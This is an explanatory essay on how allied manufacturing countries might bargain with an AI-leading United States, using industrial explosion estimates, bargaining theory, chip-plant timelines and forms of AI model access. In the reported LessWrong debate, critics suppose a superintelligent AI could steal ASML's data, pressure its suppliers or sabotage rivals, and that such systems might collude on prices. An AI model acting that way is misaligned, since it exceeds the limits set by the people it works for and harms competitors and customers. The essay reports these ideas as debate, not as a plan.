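# What manufacturing allies could demand from a country that leads in AI

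## Why an AI leader might need other countries' factories

AI systems can design a product, plan its production and tell workers how to make it, but making it still takes factories, machines, materials and skilled workers. Most of these are outside the United States, whose companies have the most capable AI. The United States may need its allies' industry to turn its lead in AI into chips, robots, machinery and power equipment. The allies may want something in return, such as access to the AI, other technology or military guarantees.

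In such a bargain, the *leader* is the state whose companies have the most capable AI, in the main case the United States. A *host* is an allied state whose factories supply the leader's AI-driven buildout, such as Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. The leader's most distinctive goods are *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes *compute*, or computing power, which comes mostly from AI chips in data centres.

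The United States accounts for about 17% of world manufacturing value added (the value factories add to their inputs), down from 22% in 2004, according to World Bank figures reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, July 2026). China accounts for about 28%, the eurozone 15% and Japan 5%, so more than half of the world's manufacturing takes place outside both the United States and China, its main rival. The gap between the two countries is wider in automation. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of new installations worldwide, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. American factories installed almost 38,500, Japanese ones about 36,200 and South Korean ones 30,000.

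### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Factories would matter far more than they do now in an *industrial explosion*, in which physical output grows faster and faster once AI and robots can build more factories and robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect it to unfold in three stages.

The first is AI-directed human labour. Workers carry phones or other sensors, and an AI system monitors what they do, advises them in real time, improves the process and coordinates people across large projects. Davidson and Hadshar place this first because it needs better AI but not better robots. They think it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, based on three rough factors. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best would roughly double output, bringing ordinary firms up to the level of the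 best would roughly triple it, and moving people into manual work from office jobs that AI has taken over would double it again. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to ten.

The last factor is the weakest. One reader of the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so people switching jobs could hardly double the number of manual workers quickly. Without that factor, the gain is about sixfold. The other two factors may also overlap, since a top firm's advantage comes partly from its workers. Even so, a sixfold gain would be very large, and it would come from people and factories that already exist.

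In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and the factories begin to copy themselves. This happens across a network of plants, not within a single robot. The plants make parts for machines that make further machines, until the network has reproduced itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that one such doubling would take about a year with present physical technology, and they reach this figure in two ways. First, US manufacturing in 2022 produced value equal to about half the worth of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or less if AI runs the plants better. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour brings it back down to about one.

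These estimates are loose. The appendix to the first version, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), ends with a longer range of "a few years, rather than months or decades". By comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots took almost seven years to double to its present five million.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things replicate faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks.

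In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for the second stage by another method. Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. From such data one can compute the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it made all its own inputs, including workers. In the textbook form, output *x* must cover the inputs that production uses up, *Ax*, and the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*, *gBx*. The fastest rate is the *g* at which *x = Ax + gBx*, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*.

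According to Binder, a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017 would double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes. More machines would be of little use without more people to run them.

Getting to full automation takes longer. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double for the first time because the economy starts with few autonomous robots and few machine tools for building more. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two years to double again. Meanwhile, investors bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods rise.

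### Why hosts matter most at the start

During the first stage, AI multiplies the output of the workers and factories it can reach, so the gain depends on how many there are. If world manufacturing output today is 100 units, the United States produces 17, and a tenfold rise there alone would take it to 170. The same AI would add another 45 units in Japan and 135 in the eurozone. The leader could not quickly produce that extra output at home because it lacks the plants and the people.

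Once factories can copy themselves, the main benefit of a host's ordinary capacity would be the time it saves the leader. An American industrial base of 17 units that doubles every year would grow by Japan's present 5 units in four to five months. The host's replacement time, the time the leader would need to reproduce its output elsewhere, would therefore fall from years to months. This calculation overstates the leader's advantage because it treats all industrial capacity alike. A chip plant takes longer to build than a warehouse and depends on suppliers and know-how that aggregate figures leave out.

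The benefits of early help also compound. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production, so a host that supplies the first machine tools and chips contributes to all the later production they make possible. The host's bargaining power is greatest before that growth begins.

How long this period lasts is disputed. Some of the LessWrong readers thought the estimates were too slow and argued that a superintelligent AI might need only one laboratory and a few days to get nanotechnology started. If that were right, the first stage would barely happen and the hosts' factories would lose most of their importance. Others thought the estimates were too fast, because robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar with demand. That would extend how long existing industry matters, but it would also give some of the leverage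 to countries with mines and power plants.

### Who makes what

Taiwan's strength is in advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculating. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its share of the world foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). In the same data, South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026).

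Even those figures understate the concentration, since they include older and simpler chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is above 90%, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Taiwan's Semiconductor Success Is About Much More Than TSMC* (2026). In 2023, Taiwanese firms also had more than half of the world market for packaging and testing, in which a plant cuts the finished silicon wafer into chips, checks them and mounts them for use.

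South Korea supplies memory, above all *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need to receive data quickly enough. SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (the shares total 101% because of rounding). The two Korean firms hold roughly four fifths of the market. Samsung's gain that quarter came largely at SK Hynix's expense, so it did little to reduce South Korea's share.

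Japan sits further up the supply chain, and its role is harder to sum up in one percentage. Its firms make silicon wafers, specialty chemicals and the machines that other countries' chip plants rely on. In a talk in Tokyo, the historian Chris Miller said that nobody could produce AI chips without Tokyo Electron's equipment or Shin-Etsu's materials (Miller 2026, in *AI Supply Chains*).

Japan also makes robots. The Robot Report, a trade publication, called it the world's leading robot manufacturer in 2026, but this position looks less secure than its place in chip materials. According to the IFR, Chinese makers installed 195,000 industrial robots in China in 2025 and outsold foreign suppliers there.

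The list of hosts could also include the Netherlands, which Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, counts with Japan and South Korea among the allies whose technology AI hardware depends on. Miller argues more broadly that no country, including the United States and China, is close to self-sufficient in semiconductors.

### What the leader brings

American companies supply the frontier models and much of the cloud computing through which customers use them. Nvidia, AMD and Apple also design chips, which foundries such as TSMC manufacture. American companies are strong in chip-design software too. The US government protects Japan and South Korea under defence treaties, and Taiwan on looser terms. It can also restrict what American companies sell abroad, as it did in June 2026 when it briefly placed export controls on one of Anthropic's models.

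Each side therefore already relies on the other. A Taiwanese foundry would lose its best orders without Nvidia's designs, and Nvidia would have nothing to sell if the foundry stopped making its chips. In a 2026 Asia Times article, Klingler-Vidra of King's College London describes the region's governments as seeking "indispensability". They specialise in a part of the supply chain that American firms cannot do without, instead of trying to build the whole chain at home.

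### Two premises, and the doubts about them

The strong case for allied bargaining power rests on two premises. The first is that the leader's AI is far ahead. If a host country could get nearly the same models from a rival, or download them for free, the leader would have less to offer in exchange, and the rival could direct its own factories just as well.

The other premise is that good AI is plentiful but factories, machines and trained workers are scarce, so physical production is the bottleneck. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race for industrial dominance. An American government might worry about that because the United States has 17% of global manufacturing and China has 28%. The United States, the eurozone and Japan together have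 37%.

Many economists doubt that growth will explode. Binder complains that the profession has mostly declined to study the question, and cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade. Binder fairly objects that this estimate in effect assumes AI will never improve on its 2023 abilities. Miller, who takes AI's importance seriously, suggested that it might raise annual productivity growth from 2% to 2.5%. Output per worker would then double in 28 years instead of 35, still far slower than Binder's one year. Miller also expects the largest gains to come from using AI well in fields such as healthcare, logistics and finance, which would make chip plants less important.

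Binder calculates what would follow if AI could do the cognitive work that people do, without specifying when that might happen.

The bargaining question already arises on a smaller scale in today's construction of data centres. TSMC's most advanced production lines are full. Miller says that droughts and labour shortages limit how far the company can expand within Taiwan, and that American imports from the island are higher than ever. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

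The effect is visible in the accounts of the memory maker SK Hynix. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 passed 100 trillion won (about $75 billion), more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026). Its operating margin was 80%, and it had long-term agreements with 14 major customers. American cloud companies kept ordering server memory even after settling multi-year contracts, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), and contracts with price ceilings now cover about half of all memory purchases.

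These deals are between companies and cover price and volume. A host government that wanted to trade the same scarce goods for model access or a security guarantee would first need some power over the firms that make them.

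## How bargaining power would divide the gains

Suppose a host government does control its firms, and that it and the American government each negotiate as a single party. Both want a deal, because American AI and the host's factories produce more together than apart, but they disagree over how to divide the extra output. In economists' models of this problem, the division depends mainly on what each side has without a deal, how long each can wait, and whether either could get a better deal elsewhere.

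### Dividing the surplus

The *surplus* is how much more two parties have in total with an agreement than without one. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates it with a house sale. The owner would accept £50,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so the surplus is £20,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. If they are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000.

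A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it receives while it has no agreement. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) writes this product as (*u₁ − q₁*)(*u₂ − q₂*), where *u₁* and *u₂* are the parties' payoffs from the deal and *q₁* and *q₂* are their disagreement payoffs. When the parties are dividing a fixed total, the product is largest when their gains are equal, so each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus.

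Suppose a leader and a host together produce 100 units a year, but without an agreement the leader would produce 60 and the host 10. If they split the surplus of 30 equally, the leader ends up with 75 and the host with 25. If the leader then builds factories that raise what it can produce alone to 85, while joint output stays at 100, the surplus falls to 5 and the split becomes 87.5 and 12.5. The host's factories are as productive as before, but its income has halved because the leader needs them less.

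This example assumes that the new American factories duplicate what the host already makes. If they added to it instead, joint output would rise to 125 and the surplus would still be 30. The leader would get 100 and the host would keep its 25. American chip plants therefore do little harm to a host's bargaining position while demand exceeds what the two countries can make together, as it does today. They start to weaken that position when they could take over the host's orders.

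### Waiting and walking away

An *outside option* is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation for good. It affects the outcome differently from the disagreement payoff. In Muthoo's example, the owner's disagreement payoff comes from living in the house while haggling over the price. The more she enjoys living there, the less she needs to sell, and the higher the price she can get. An offer from another buyer is an outside option, and it helps her only if it beats the deal she would get anyway. If the two would have settled on £60,000, a rival offer of £63,000 raises the price to £63,000, but an offer of £59,000 changes nothing because the buyer knows she would not take it.

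The same holds for a host that could take its factories to China. In the example above, the host gets 25 from the leader. A Chinese offer worth 20 would not improve that, since the host would be worse off accepting it. A Chinese offer worth 30 would force the leader to match it, leaving the leader with 70. Wrongly treating the offer of 20 as the host's disagreement payoff would give a surplus of 20 and suggest that the host could demand 30. People often make this mistake about allies' leverage when they count any alternative partner as a source of strength.

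*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two methods in the laboratory. The prediction that outside options matter only if someone would really leave performed well, but it depends on how the talks work. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that if a party can walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer, an ultimatum may become believable and the model no longer gives a single answer.

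Which disagreement payoff to use depends on why the parties are in a hurry to agree. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two reasons: impatience, and the risk that talks break down. In both cases the outcome approaches Nash's solution if the right disagreement payoffs are used. If the main reason is impatience, each side's disagreement payoff is what it receives while the talks continue. If the main reason is the risk that some outside event will end the talks, it is what that side would have after the event.

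One such event is the discovery of a substitute. Muthoo gives the example of two firms dividing the returns from a new technology when a third firm invents a better one. An AI leader might itself discover a substitute, such as a chip design that needs far less high-bandwidth memory. Suppose this would leave the leader with 90 units and the host with 5 without a deal. If the risk of such a discovery dominated the talks, the host would settle for 7.5 units instead of 25, even before the discovery was made. The leader's skill at research would therefore give it some leverage in talks even over products that it cannot yet replace.

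### Who can afford to wait

The equal split rests on the assumption that both sides are equally patient. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how the division changes when they are not. In his model, two parties take turns proposing a division, and each refusal means waiting another round. A party's *discount factor* is the value it places on receiving something one round later, as a fraction of the value of receiving it now. With a factor of 0.95, waiting one round reduces the value by 5%.

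Let *d₁* be the leader's discount factor and *d₂* the host's. When the leader proposes, it must offer the host just enough that the host would rather accept than wait and make its own proposal. If the leader keeps a share *x* when it proposes and the host keeps *y* when it proposes, then 1 − *x* = *d₂y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d₁x*. Solving the two equations gives the share of a leader that makes the first offer:

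*x* = (1 − *d₂*) / (1 − *d₁d₂*)

With both factors at 0.95, the leader gets about 51% of the surplus, slightly more than half because it moves first. If a race with China makes the leader desperate for chips and cuts its factor to 0.80, its share falls to about 21%. The table applies these shares to the surplus of 30 in the earlier example.

| Leader's discount factor | Host's discount factor | Leader's share of surplus | Final division of 100 |
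|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 51% | 75 and 25 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 21% | 66 and 34 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 56% | 77 and 23 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 68% | 80 and 20 |

The lower two rows show why a race does not always favour the host. A host whose factories will soon be replaceable also has reason to hurry, because a contract it could sign this year may not be available in three years. If the host is as impatient as the leader, the gains are again divided roughly equally. If it is more impatient, it gets less than it would have without the race.

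An industrial explosion could greatly weaken the leader's bargaining position, because the leader would lose so much by waiting. If its economy doubled every year, a one-year delay would halve its output at every later date, which corresponds to a yearly discount factor of 0.5. If the host discounted the future by 5% a year and the two sides exchanged offers every month, the leader would get 7% of the surplus. This assumes that the host's own growth doesn't depend on the deal. If it did, the host would lose as much by waiting as the leader, and they would split the surplus about equally.

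Rubinstein also considered the case in which each side pays a fixed cost for every round of delay, such as the cost of keeping a factory or data centre idle. A small difference between the two sides' costs can then decide the outcome. The proposer takes the whole surplus if its cost is lower, but gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round if its cost is higher. Real negotiations are unlikely to be so lopsided, but the contrast with the discounting model is a reason not to take the percentages in the table too literally.

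Governments can also stockpile goods so that they can hold out longer in negotiations. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher's government had the British Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it confronted the miners' union. An American stockpile of memory chips would work the same way, although chips lose value faster than coal because better ones appear.

Real bargainers also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the result. The players tended to refuse offers they thought unfair. An elected government would probably find it even harder to accept a 7% share, however large the total gains.

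### How long replacement takes

The leader's disagreement payoff rises as it replaces the host's output, so its bargaining power depends heavily on how long replacement takes. TSMC's plants in Arizona provide the best evidence for chips. TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States. Its first Arizona plant, which makes 4-nanometre chips, began volume production more than four years later, in late 2024, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Its yields, the proportion of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan.

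Later plants are not much quicker. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that the building for the second Arizona plant is complete and that TSMC planned to start moving equipment into it in the fourth quarter of 2026. Volume production of 3-nanometre chips should follow in the second half of 2027, so installing the machines and getting them working takes about a year even after the building is finished. American customers can speed things up a little. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that TSMC had brought production at the second plant forward from 2028 because they urged it to.

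The third plant is due to receive equipment in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026, as part of a $265 billion programme, but has not announced a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). According to the City of Phoenix page, Arizona would have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond once the announced plants are complete, so most of the company's most advanced production would still be elsewhere.

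These figures probably understate how long the United States would need to replace a host that refused to help. TSMC brought its own manufacturing process, engineers and suppliers to Arizona, and a competitor would have to develop much of that itself. The Arizona plants weaken Taiwan's bargaining position, because an American government could keep some production going if it lost access to the island, but they weaken TSMC's much less, because the company still owns them.

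The Arizona timetable is at best a rough guide for high-bandwidth memory. Memory plants also need clean rooms and long periods of adjustment, but the United States could replace South Korean supply by expanding its own memory maker, Micron, which should be easier than creating a second TSMC.

Robots and their parts are quicker to replace. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and more often ten to twelve. In most Western countries, building one takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is faster. Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and similar conversions could provide the first American robot factories.

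The scarcest robot parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went into a humanoid. That is about 30 times the 16,000 made in 2025.

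Japanese firms are established makers of reducers, but this does not give Japan the kind of leverage that Taiwan has from chips. Reducers need accuracy in micrometres, whereas chips need it in nanometres, and reducers can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and think output could rise ten- to thirtyfold if demand suddenly soared. The United States could therefore replace Japanese reducers fairly quickly, but much of the new capacity is Chinese, so the quickest substitute might come from its main rival.

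Historical evidence suggests that urgency can speed up production. In Denain and Rivière's most comparable cases, a shock to demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter-plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year once it began. Yet the American synthetic rubber industry, which started from almost nothing, took four years to build even with massive government funding. Rubber may be the closer precedent for a leader cut off from a foreign supplier.

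### Would AI shorten the wait?

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out both robots that build robots and superintelligent AI that directs the work. Their figures therefore describe the start of an industrial explosion better than its later stages.

Better management alone could save a lot of time in building factories. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while comparable Western projects often take two years or more, even though both use much the same construction technology. Planning, permits, nearby suppliers and experienced workers therefore probably account for much of the delay. AI could help with planning and training, and perhaps with finding faults in new equipment, but it cannot grant permits or put a cluster of parts suppliers next to a new factory.

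To replace Taiwan's chip plants, the United States would need Japanese and Dutch machines, so Japan and the Netherlands would partly control how fast it could do so. Whether they would use that control together depends on coalition politics as much as on engineering.

The same replacement time matters more when the rest of the economy is growing faster. At 3% annual growth, a project that starts four years late forgoes about 12% growth. In an economy that doubles every year, it forgoes a 16-fold increase. Shortening the replacement time to nine months would reduce that to about 1.7-fold. These figures are upper limits, since a missing part rarely halts everything else. Still, a fast-growing leader could become more dependent on an ally for a while, even as it gets better at building things.

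But the economy could not keep doubling every year for long if chip plants still took four years to build. An economy can double in a year only if it can build most of what it needs in about that time. If chip plants took four years and everything else needed chips in proportion, chip production would slow the growth of the whole economy. Either AI cuts the time needed to build chip plants and Taiwan loses its advantage, or the plants remain slow to build and delay the explosive growth. Taiwan would gain from the second outcome, but its gain would be a share of a smaller boom.

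### Could the leader refuse to trade?

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader needs the host. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers the more extreme possibility that a country far enough ahead could stop trading with everyone else, accept a temporary loss and still end up with nearly all of the world's output. Davidson describes the essay's conclusions as lightly held.

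Davidson models the accelerating growth of an industrial explosion with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y₀* / (1 − *kY₀t*), where *Y₀* is the country's initial output and *k* is a constant. This makes a country's growth rate proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and the gap widens. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead. If it keeps that 14-year lead until both economies double every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

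Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. If the United States has 25% of world output and the countries producing the other 75% trade among themselves, they outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others on its own. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 72%. But Britain took four centuries and started from 1%. A tiny share is much easier to multiply by eight than a large one, so the comparison is little evidence that an economy of America's size could do it.

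The leader must also survive without imports. Davidson supposes for illustration that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's output, so it would outgrow the rest. If its output doubled every year, it would recover to its former level in about 19 months. Other countries might therefore accept a trade deal that spared everyone the loss but let the leader pull ahead. The leader could also reduce its dependence on imports gradually.

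This step is weaker than it looks because it assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world produces 40. If losing its chip supply cuts the leader's output to a third, while the others' output falls only to two thirds, the leader is left with 20 units and the others with about 27. The leader now produces less than half of the total and is falling behind. Whether it could safely stop trading depends on which side would lose more, and that depends more on how long each side would take to replace its lost supplies than on total output.

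The leader also might not want to stop trading for good. Doing so is an outside option, so it should affect the terms only if the leader would be better off leaving than accepting the deal. A government that wanted to be as rich as possible would seldom choose to lose two thirds of its output. Davidson replies that a short loss may seem worth it for lasting dominance. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the possibility that an economy twice the size of its rival's might have a technological advantage equivalent to 30 years, enough for military dominance.

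If the leader and the host each cared only about their own share of world output, they would have no surplus to divide unless both gained at the expense of a third country. In the version Davidson thinks most likely, the United States and its allies, who together already have more than half of world output, restrict AI technology and outgrow authoritarian countries. The hosts would then be partners, though they might still worry that the bloc could later split and its larger part outgrow the smaller.

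### Why the gains might stay abroad

Davidson doubts the argument mainly because technology spreads. Inventions are usually easier to copy than to make. Other countries can take apart a robot or a chip, and can train their own AI on the answers of a model that an American company sells. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many sales its companies wanted to make. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort, and is unsure whether it would make one.

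Production would also tend to stay where the factories are. In Davidson's example, American AI directs German workers as they build robots in existing German factories, and those robots then help build the next generation nearby. Even with a large American lead in AI, Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place in other countries.

Countries that host factories won't necessarily receive the profits, and competition among AI companies could help them more than any negotiation. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. But if several companies offered similar AI, they would bid against each other for access to the best factories, and Davidson thinks most of the gains might then go to the manufacturers.

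In bargaining theory, a second AI company raises a manufacturer's share only if it could offer more than the manufacturer would get without it. Suppose a Japanese machine maker and the best AI company can create a surplus of 30 together. If no other AI company is suitable, they split it equally and the manufacturer gets 15. If a second company's AI would create a surplus of 27, that company would give up almost all of it to win the contract, so the best company has to offer at least 27 and keeps no more than 3. But if the second company's AI would create a surplus of only 12, it doesn't change the split, because even a bid of 12 is less than the 15 the manufacturer already gets.

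Binmore and colleagues emphasise that the result in their example of one seller and two buyers is highly sensitive to how the parties can communicate. A seller that can hear both bids at once is in a different position from one that must negotiate with one buyer at a time. A host government could help its manufacturers by making the bidding open. Signing an exclusive agreement with one AI company in exchange for early access would hurt them.

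The American government could limit competition among its AI companies by banning sales abroad or requiring them to sell on common terms. Davidson notes that a ban would greatly reduce their revenue and could shift business to Chinese companies. The AI companies can also make suppliers such as Samsung and SK Hynix compete with each other. A host country therefore keeps more of the gains if its factories are harder to replace than the AI that runs them.

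Governments could also collect a share through taxes. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, Davidson pointed out that output from American-owned factories in Germany would still be German output, and that Germany could tax it. Taxing that output may be simpler for a host government than getting its companies to bargain on its behalf.

### The advantage of a head start

Some readers on LessWrong thought that a large enough lead in AI would overcome all of these obstacles. The most detailed criticism drew on *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which argues from historical cases that one party could gain an overwhelming advantage even if AI advanced gradually. The critic argued that people copy technology at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product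 and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete.

Davidson replied that the foreign engineers would have AI too. American or Chinese companies would sell it to them, and copying should speed up along with invention. The critic answered that this assumed they would have access to comparable AI, when a country with superintelligent AI might keep its best systems to itself for months. Davidson granted that a six-month lead could then be an enormous advantage. By one rough estimate in the exchange, it might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, all smarter and thinking four times as fast. Germany might well be unable to catch up using Chinese AI.

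The 2019 argument had a flaw that its author later acknowledged. When the whole field speeds up, a given lead lasts less time, because rivals cover the same ground sooner. A country can stay several months ahead only if it makes most of the discoveries itself and keeps them secret. That is more plausible if AI systems inside one company do the research than if thousands of people in many companies do.

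The two sides also disagreed about whether the leader could get around a supplier that refused its terms. Their example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thought ASML would be in a strong position because it has a near monopoly. If the leading AI company offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the next one. The critic thought a superintelligent AI would get around ASML. It could steal ASML's data, buy the company, or pay its suppliers to switch customers and then build the machines itself in less than six months. Davidson doubted that theft would work, since much of the knowledge is on isolated computers or in people's heads, and expected many months of delay even with the suppliers' help.

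Another reader doubted that competition would help the hosts, because there might be only a few AI companies, and superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate on prices instead of undercutting each other. The reader compared this to European expansion after 1500, when several powers competed fiercely for the labour and raw materials of other continents, but the people who supplied them did not receive most of the gains. The comparison is a fair warning about relying on competition, although those powers often took what they wanted by force, which a bargaining model does not cover.

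How the gains are divided would depend largely on how long the leader's rivals stay behind. Davidson thought the critic's strongest argument was that the leader could hold them back for years, for example through sabotage. ASML would then have no second AI company to wait for. If the lead were only a few months, a supplier would lose little by waiting compared with what it could gain from a second bidder.

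## AI model access and computing power as payment

The most obvious way for the United States to compensate its hosts is with AI. Its companies already sell frontier models, which the hosts cannot easily make themselves. But access can take at least six forms, and the US government or US companies could withdraw some of them within hours.

### What access can mean

Most foreign customers use AI models on ordinary commercial terms. They subscribe to a chatbot or pay for each answer their software requests from a model over the internet. *Access parity* is a promise that a host's users will get the same models as the leader's own users, at the same time. Developers offer some models only to vetted organisations, or "trusted partners", because criminals or hostile states could misuse them. A host might also want its ministries and armed forces to have the same models as their American counterparts.

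The remaining two forms give the host something physical. One is a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers a computer needs to run it, stored in a data centre in the host country. The other is a guaranteed allocation of AI chips, on which the host can run whatever it likes.

| Form of access | Worth to the host | Cost to the leader | How easily the leader can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | Most everyday gains from AI | Customers pay, but they use scarce compute | Very easily, since the company sets the terms |
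| Access parity | Protection against a head start for American firms | Small, except in a compute shortage | A company would break a contract; the government could override it |
| Trusted-partner access | Early repair of software flaws in banks and power grids | Vetting, and a risk of leaks | Within days, one organisation at a time |
| Government and military parity | Defence and intelligence tools as good as the leader's | Loss of an intelligence advantage | Easily, and perhaps without the host noticing |
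| Weights on host soil | A model that could keep running after a cut-off | A risk of theft | Slowly, if the host controls the machines |
| Guaranteed chips | Freedom to run or train any model | Fewer chips for American data centres | Easily for future deliveries, hardly at all for past ones |

Even ordinary use of a frontier model ties up chips that could serve someone else. In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts this with a software licence, since Microsoft can supply one more copy of a program for almost nothing. Leicht wrote in May 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was looking for capacity in other firms' data centres, including those of its rival xAI. A given level of ability gets cheaper over time, but the newest models have been getting more expensive to run. In a shortage, serving a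 Korean firm can mean turning away an American one, and Leicht thinks American customers may be offered capacity first.

Access parity insures a host country against getting new models late. It adds nothing while a company sells the same model everywhere, and its value depends on how much a delay would hurt. Suppose a host's economy matches the leader's but runs three months behind because its firms get each new model three months late. If both economies grow by 3% a year, the host's output is 0.7% lower than the leader's. If both double every year, it is 16% lower, and a six-month delay would make it 29% lower. Leicht similarly argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a few months' lead in research matters little while a new product takes two years to leave the production line, but could compound once factories and product cycles speed up.

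Parity for governments would be harder to obtain and to check. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency such as the US National Security Agency exploits some software flaws in secret, and would like to know which of those flaws a new model can find before anyone repairs them. Sharing the model early would give up that advantage. An ally could not easily tell whether it had received everything, because it would not know what the agency was using.

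Storing a model's weights in the host country offers the best protection against a sudden cut-off, but only if the host controls the machines. If the developer runs the data centre, it can still switch the model off. The copy also becomes outdated as new models appear. Leicht notes that many countries have barely begun to think about securing their data centres, which makes developers reluctant to send weights there.

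### Allied access before the controls

Trusted-partner access became an issue between governments in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on sale, so that they could repair their own systems first. The partners it announced were American corporations.

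Japan gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model by asking the US government. Officials from Japan's three largest banks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent when he visited the country in May, and the American side signalled that it would consider their request favourably, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, as Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

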